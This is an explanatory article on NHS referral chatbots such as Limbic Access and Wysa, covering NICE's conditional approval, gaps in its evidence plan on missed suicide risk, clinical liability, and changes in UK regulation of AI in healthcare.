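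A psychological wellbeing practitioner who skipped the questions about suicide because the chatbot's report looked reassuring would have a weak defence. NHS England tells practitioners not to take a patient's denial at face value and expects them to make a safety plan with every patient. NICE also states that its guidance doesn't override healthcare professionals' responsibility for their decisions about individual patients.

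A service can be liable for more than its clinicians' decisions. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the Supreme Court found the trust negligent because a receptionist gave misleading information to a man who came to an emergency department with a head injury. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. A court could well apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that leads somebody to believe a clinician will soon read their answers when nobody will read them until Monday.

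The company's liability is less settled. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied online. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the software itself can't be sued.

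The same article covers a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise the government. The call drew 761 responses, and between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. People who answer a call for evidence tend to want change, so these figures don't measure opinion across the health service.

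In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors and other professionals, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. She agreed that professionals shouldn't be held responsible for risks they can't realistically manage.

That principle divides blame for a chatbot referral fairly. A PWP can manage the risk of not asking about suicide, so they should answer for it. They can't manage the level at which the software flags an answer, or an alert that sat unread for three weeks before the appointment. Blame is harder to assign when questions are dropped in a 30-minute appointment, because the service chose the length but the PWP chose which questions to drop. A court would probably look at both.

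### What NICE allows, and for how long

NICE published its early value assessment on 24 July 2025 as HTE30 and now lists it as HTG756. It allows NHS services to use Limbic Access and the Wysa Digital Referral Assistant for people aged 16 and over while the companies collect more evidence. NICE describes the products as options, so services don't have to buy them, but those that do can pay from core NHS funds. NICE made no recommendation on a third product, Sensely's AskFirst, because the company supplied no information and the external assessment group found none.

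NICE attached conditions to the recommendation:

- The companies must be generating the evidence that NICE has asked for, and must arrange the funding themselves.
- The products need regulatory approval, including under NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, and how well a product works with other systems.
- The companies had six months, until 24 January 2026, to confirm that agreements to collect the evidence were in place. They must then report to NICE every year.

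The period lasts three years, to July 2028. NICE will then decide whether services can adopt the products routinely, and it advises services to consider this when they negotiate contract lengths. The guidance says NICE "may" revise or withdraw the recommendation if the companies don't meet the conditions. But NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025), published the same day, says NICE "will" withdraw the guidance if the companies fail to meet the monitoring conditions.

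### Whether the evidence plan covers missed risk

The plan doesn't include measuring the sensitivity of the risk flags, how many people in danger the software missed, or how often clinicians override its suggestions. The committee won't be able to recommend the products without three groups of essential evidence: the quality of the information and its effect on the assessment, the effect on clinical decisions and quality of life, and the effect on resources. Evidence on users' experience is desirable but not essential.

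The measures include changes in treatment, scores on the standard questionnaires, attendance, waiting times, costs, and the time clinicians take to review the chatbot's information. The plan also sets minimum standards for a future recommendation, which cover clinical impact compared with standard care, acceptability and uptake, and savings of time or money. Safety isn't a separate standard, so a company could meet them all without finding out how many suicidal people its chatbot had failed to flag.

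Two parts of the plan come close. The first is a duty to tell NICE as soon as possible about "new safety concerns", which depends on somebody noticing a concern. If a clinician discovers a suicide plan in a patient the software didn't flag, writes a safety plan and moves on to the next patient, the company may never hear that its software missed it.

NICE also wants a study of diagnostic accuracy if services use a product's suggested problem descriptors. The study would compare clinicians working alone, clinicians who can see the suggestions, and a standard diagnostic interview such as the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview. In practice, the request applies only to Limbic. The plan doesn't require separate results for right and wrong suggestions, which the study would need to measure automation bias.

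The study could check for missed risk for little extra money. The suggested interview already has a section on suicidality, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with the software's flag. If 2% of people were in acute danger, 500 interviews would find about ten of them. That is too few to estimate sensitivity well, but enough to show if the flag misses most of them.

NICE dealt better with version changes. Researchers must report which version they studied, and companies must tell NICE if a product changes enough to affect the evidence. These rules should stop companies from relying on results from older software without saying so.

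### Why the committee judged the tools low risk

NICE gives several reasons for the committee's low-risk judgement. The two most important are that the software informs a healthcare professional and makes no clinical judgement on its own, and that people can still use another referral route. The others include users' satisfaction and the companies' safety duties.

The first reason relies on three assumptions: the software can harm a patient only through a decision about care, because it doesn't treat anyone; a clinician makes all of those decisions; and the clinician will discover any software mistake at the assessment. If all three hold, the software's mistakes do little harm.

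The last assumption holds only if the clinician checks risk as carefully as they would without the report. The argument also doesn't cover the time patients spend waiting. Where an administrator screens the referrals, who gets an early call in effect depends on the software's flag.

The committee's two main positions are also in tension. It hopes the reports will lead clinicians to better diagnoses, which requires the reports to change what clinicians think, but reports that can do this can also lead clinicians to worse diagnoses.

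A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the clinician's check. Suppose that without a chatbot, clinicians miss the danger in 30 of every 100 people at serious risk. The software flags 61 of the 100 and misses 39, as item 9 did in the American study by Simon and colleagues, and clinicians recognize the danger in everyone it flags. The table shows how many of the 100 both the software and the clinician would miss. In the middle column, clinicians miss 30% of the people the software missed, the same rate as without a chatbot. In the last column, all 30 people clinicians would miss without a chatbot are among the 39 the software missed.

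| What clinicians do with unflagged people | Missed, if the mistakes are unrelated | Missed, if the mistakes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ask as carefully as before | 12 | 30 |
| Find half as many as before | 25 | 35 |
| Stop asking | 39 | 39 |

If the chatbot's mistakes and the clinicians' mistakes are unrelated, the committee's argument is strong. Clinicians who ask as before miss 12 people instead of 30. Patients would be worse off than without a chatbot only if clinicians found fewer than nine of the 39 unflagged people, down from 27. If the mistakes overlap completely, the chatbot prevents nothing at the assessment, and patients are harmed if clinicians become any less thorough.

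A psychological wellbeing practitioner (PWP) would probably pick up some of the suicidal thoughts that the chatbot misses, but not all. Someone who hides them from the chatbot out of shame may well hide them from a PWP too. But someone who misread item 9 of the PHQ-9, or whose suicidal thoughts began during the wait, may tell the first person who asks.

The best defence of the committee is that it compared the chatbot with what services do now, which often means a clinician reading a two-line letter. A chatbot that asks nearly everyone about suicide before the wait could save lives even if it makes some clinicians a little complacent. The committee also gave only a temporary approval that NICE can withdraw, and waiting for perfect evidence would have disadvantaged people who find it easier to type than to phone. These are good reasons for a trial period, but they would be stronger if the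 evidence collected during it could show whether the clinicians' check works.

Other routes help people who can't or don't want to use a chatbot, and NICE said in its planning document that alternatives should always be available and that people should be able to save the details until they see the clinician. But other routes don't help someone whose danger the chatbot missed, because that person has already referred themselves and has no reason to phone.

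Most people may also never look for another route. Andy Wright, chief operating officer of Insight IAPT, a provider that uses Limbic Access, told Med-Tech News that most of its referrals were digital and that 90% of those came through the chatbot, which makes at least 45% of all its referrals. The committee said people were unlikely to lose out if services kept several referral methods open, but NICE didn't make this a condition of using the products, so a service could close its phone line and still meet the conditions.

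### What is changing in regulation

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations on 10 September. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the response makes no immediate legal changes. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds that the government has promised legislation on software and AI devices but is still working out the detail.

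The recommendation on device classes matters most to Wysa. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that many AI products are self-declared as Class I, leaving regulators with a limited understanding of their risks. It said some may need more oversight than self-registration before use, and called for a new classification system based on clinical risk. Under such a system, a chatbot that screens for suicide risk would be an obvious candidate for an outside audit, whether or not it suggests a diagnosis.

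The change could also go the other way. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the trade body techUK, reports that the Commission wants clarity about when administrative tools and some low-risk decision support aren't medical devices. A company could argue that a referral form with a chat window is administrative. NICE's description of these products as low risk would help the company's case, even though NICE's committee wasn't deciding a question of device law and relied on clinicians to catch mistakes.

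Recommendation 28, as listed in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, would have contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state who is responsible for each risk control. According to HTN, the Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after a product goes live. For a referral chatbot, the contract could say who reads a crisis alert at night and how quickly, and who keeps the log. Recommendation 33 would have providers train staff to use AI.

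The Commission also wants better reporting. Clinicians can already report problems with medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but many don't know that it covers AI devices, according to the call for evidence. Without any new law, services could start by asking PWPs to file a report whenever a patient the chatbot didn't flag turns out to have a suicide plan.

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which regulators and companies work out together how to test and regulate new products. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), it extends the agency's existing AI Airlock, builds on the Commission's recommendations, and is part of a programme funded by the charity Wellcome. The announcement's examples are AI that provides therapeutic support and virtual reality therapy,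 not referral chatbots, and the MHRA doesn't name any companies taking part.

NICE does its share of the work in its HTA Lab, where it tries out evaluation methods without affecting its live assessments, so the conditions on Limbic Access and Wysa stay as they are. But the Airlock would be a sensible place to settle how a company should test a suicide risk flag, including how many unflagged people a clinician must interview before the company can claim that the flag works. If the regulators agreed on a method soon, NICE could add it to the evidence plan before the three years end.
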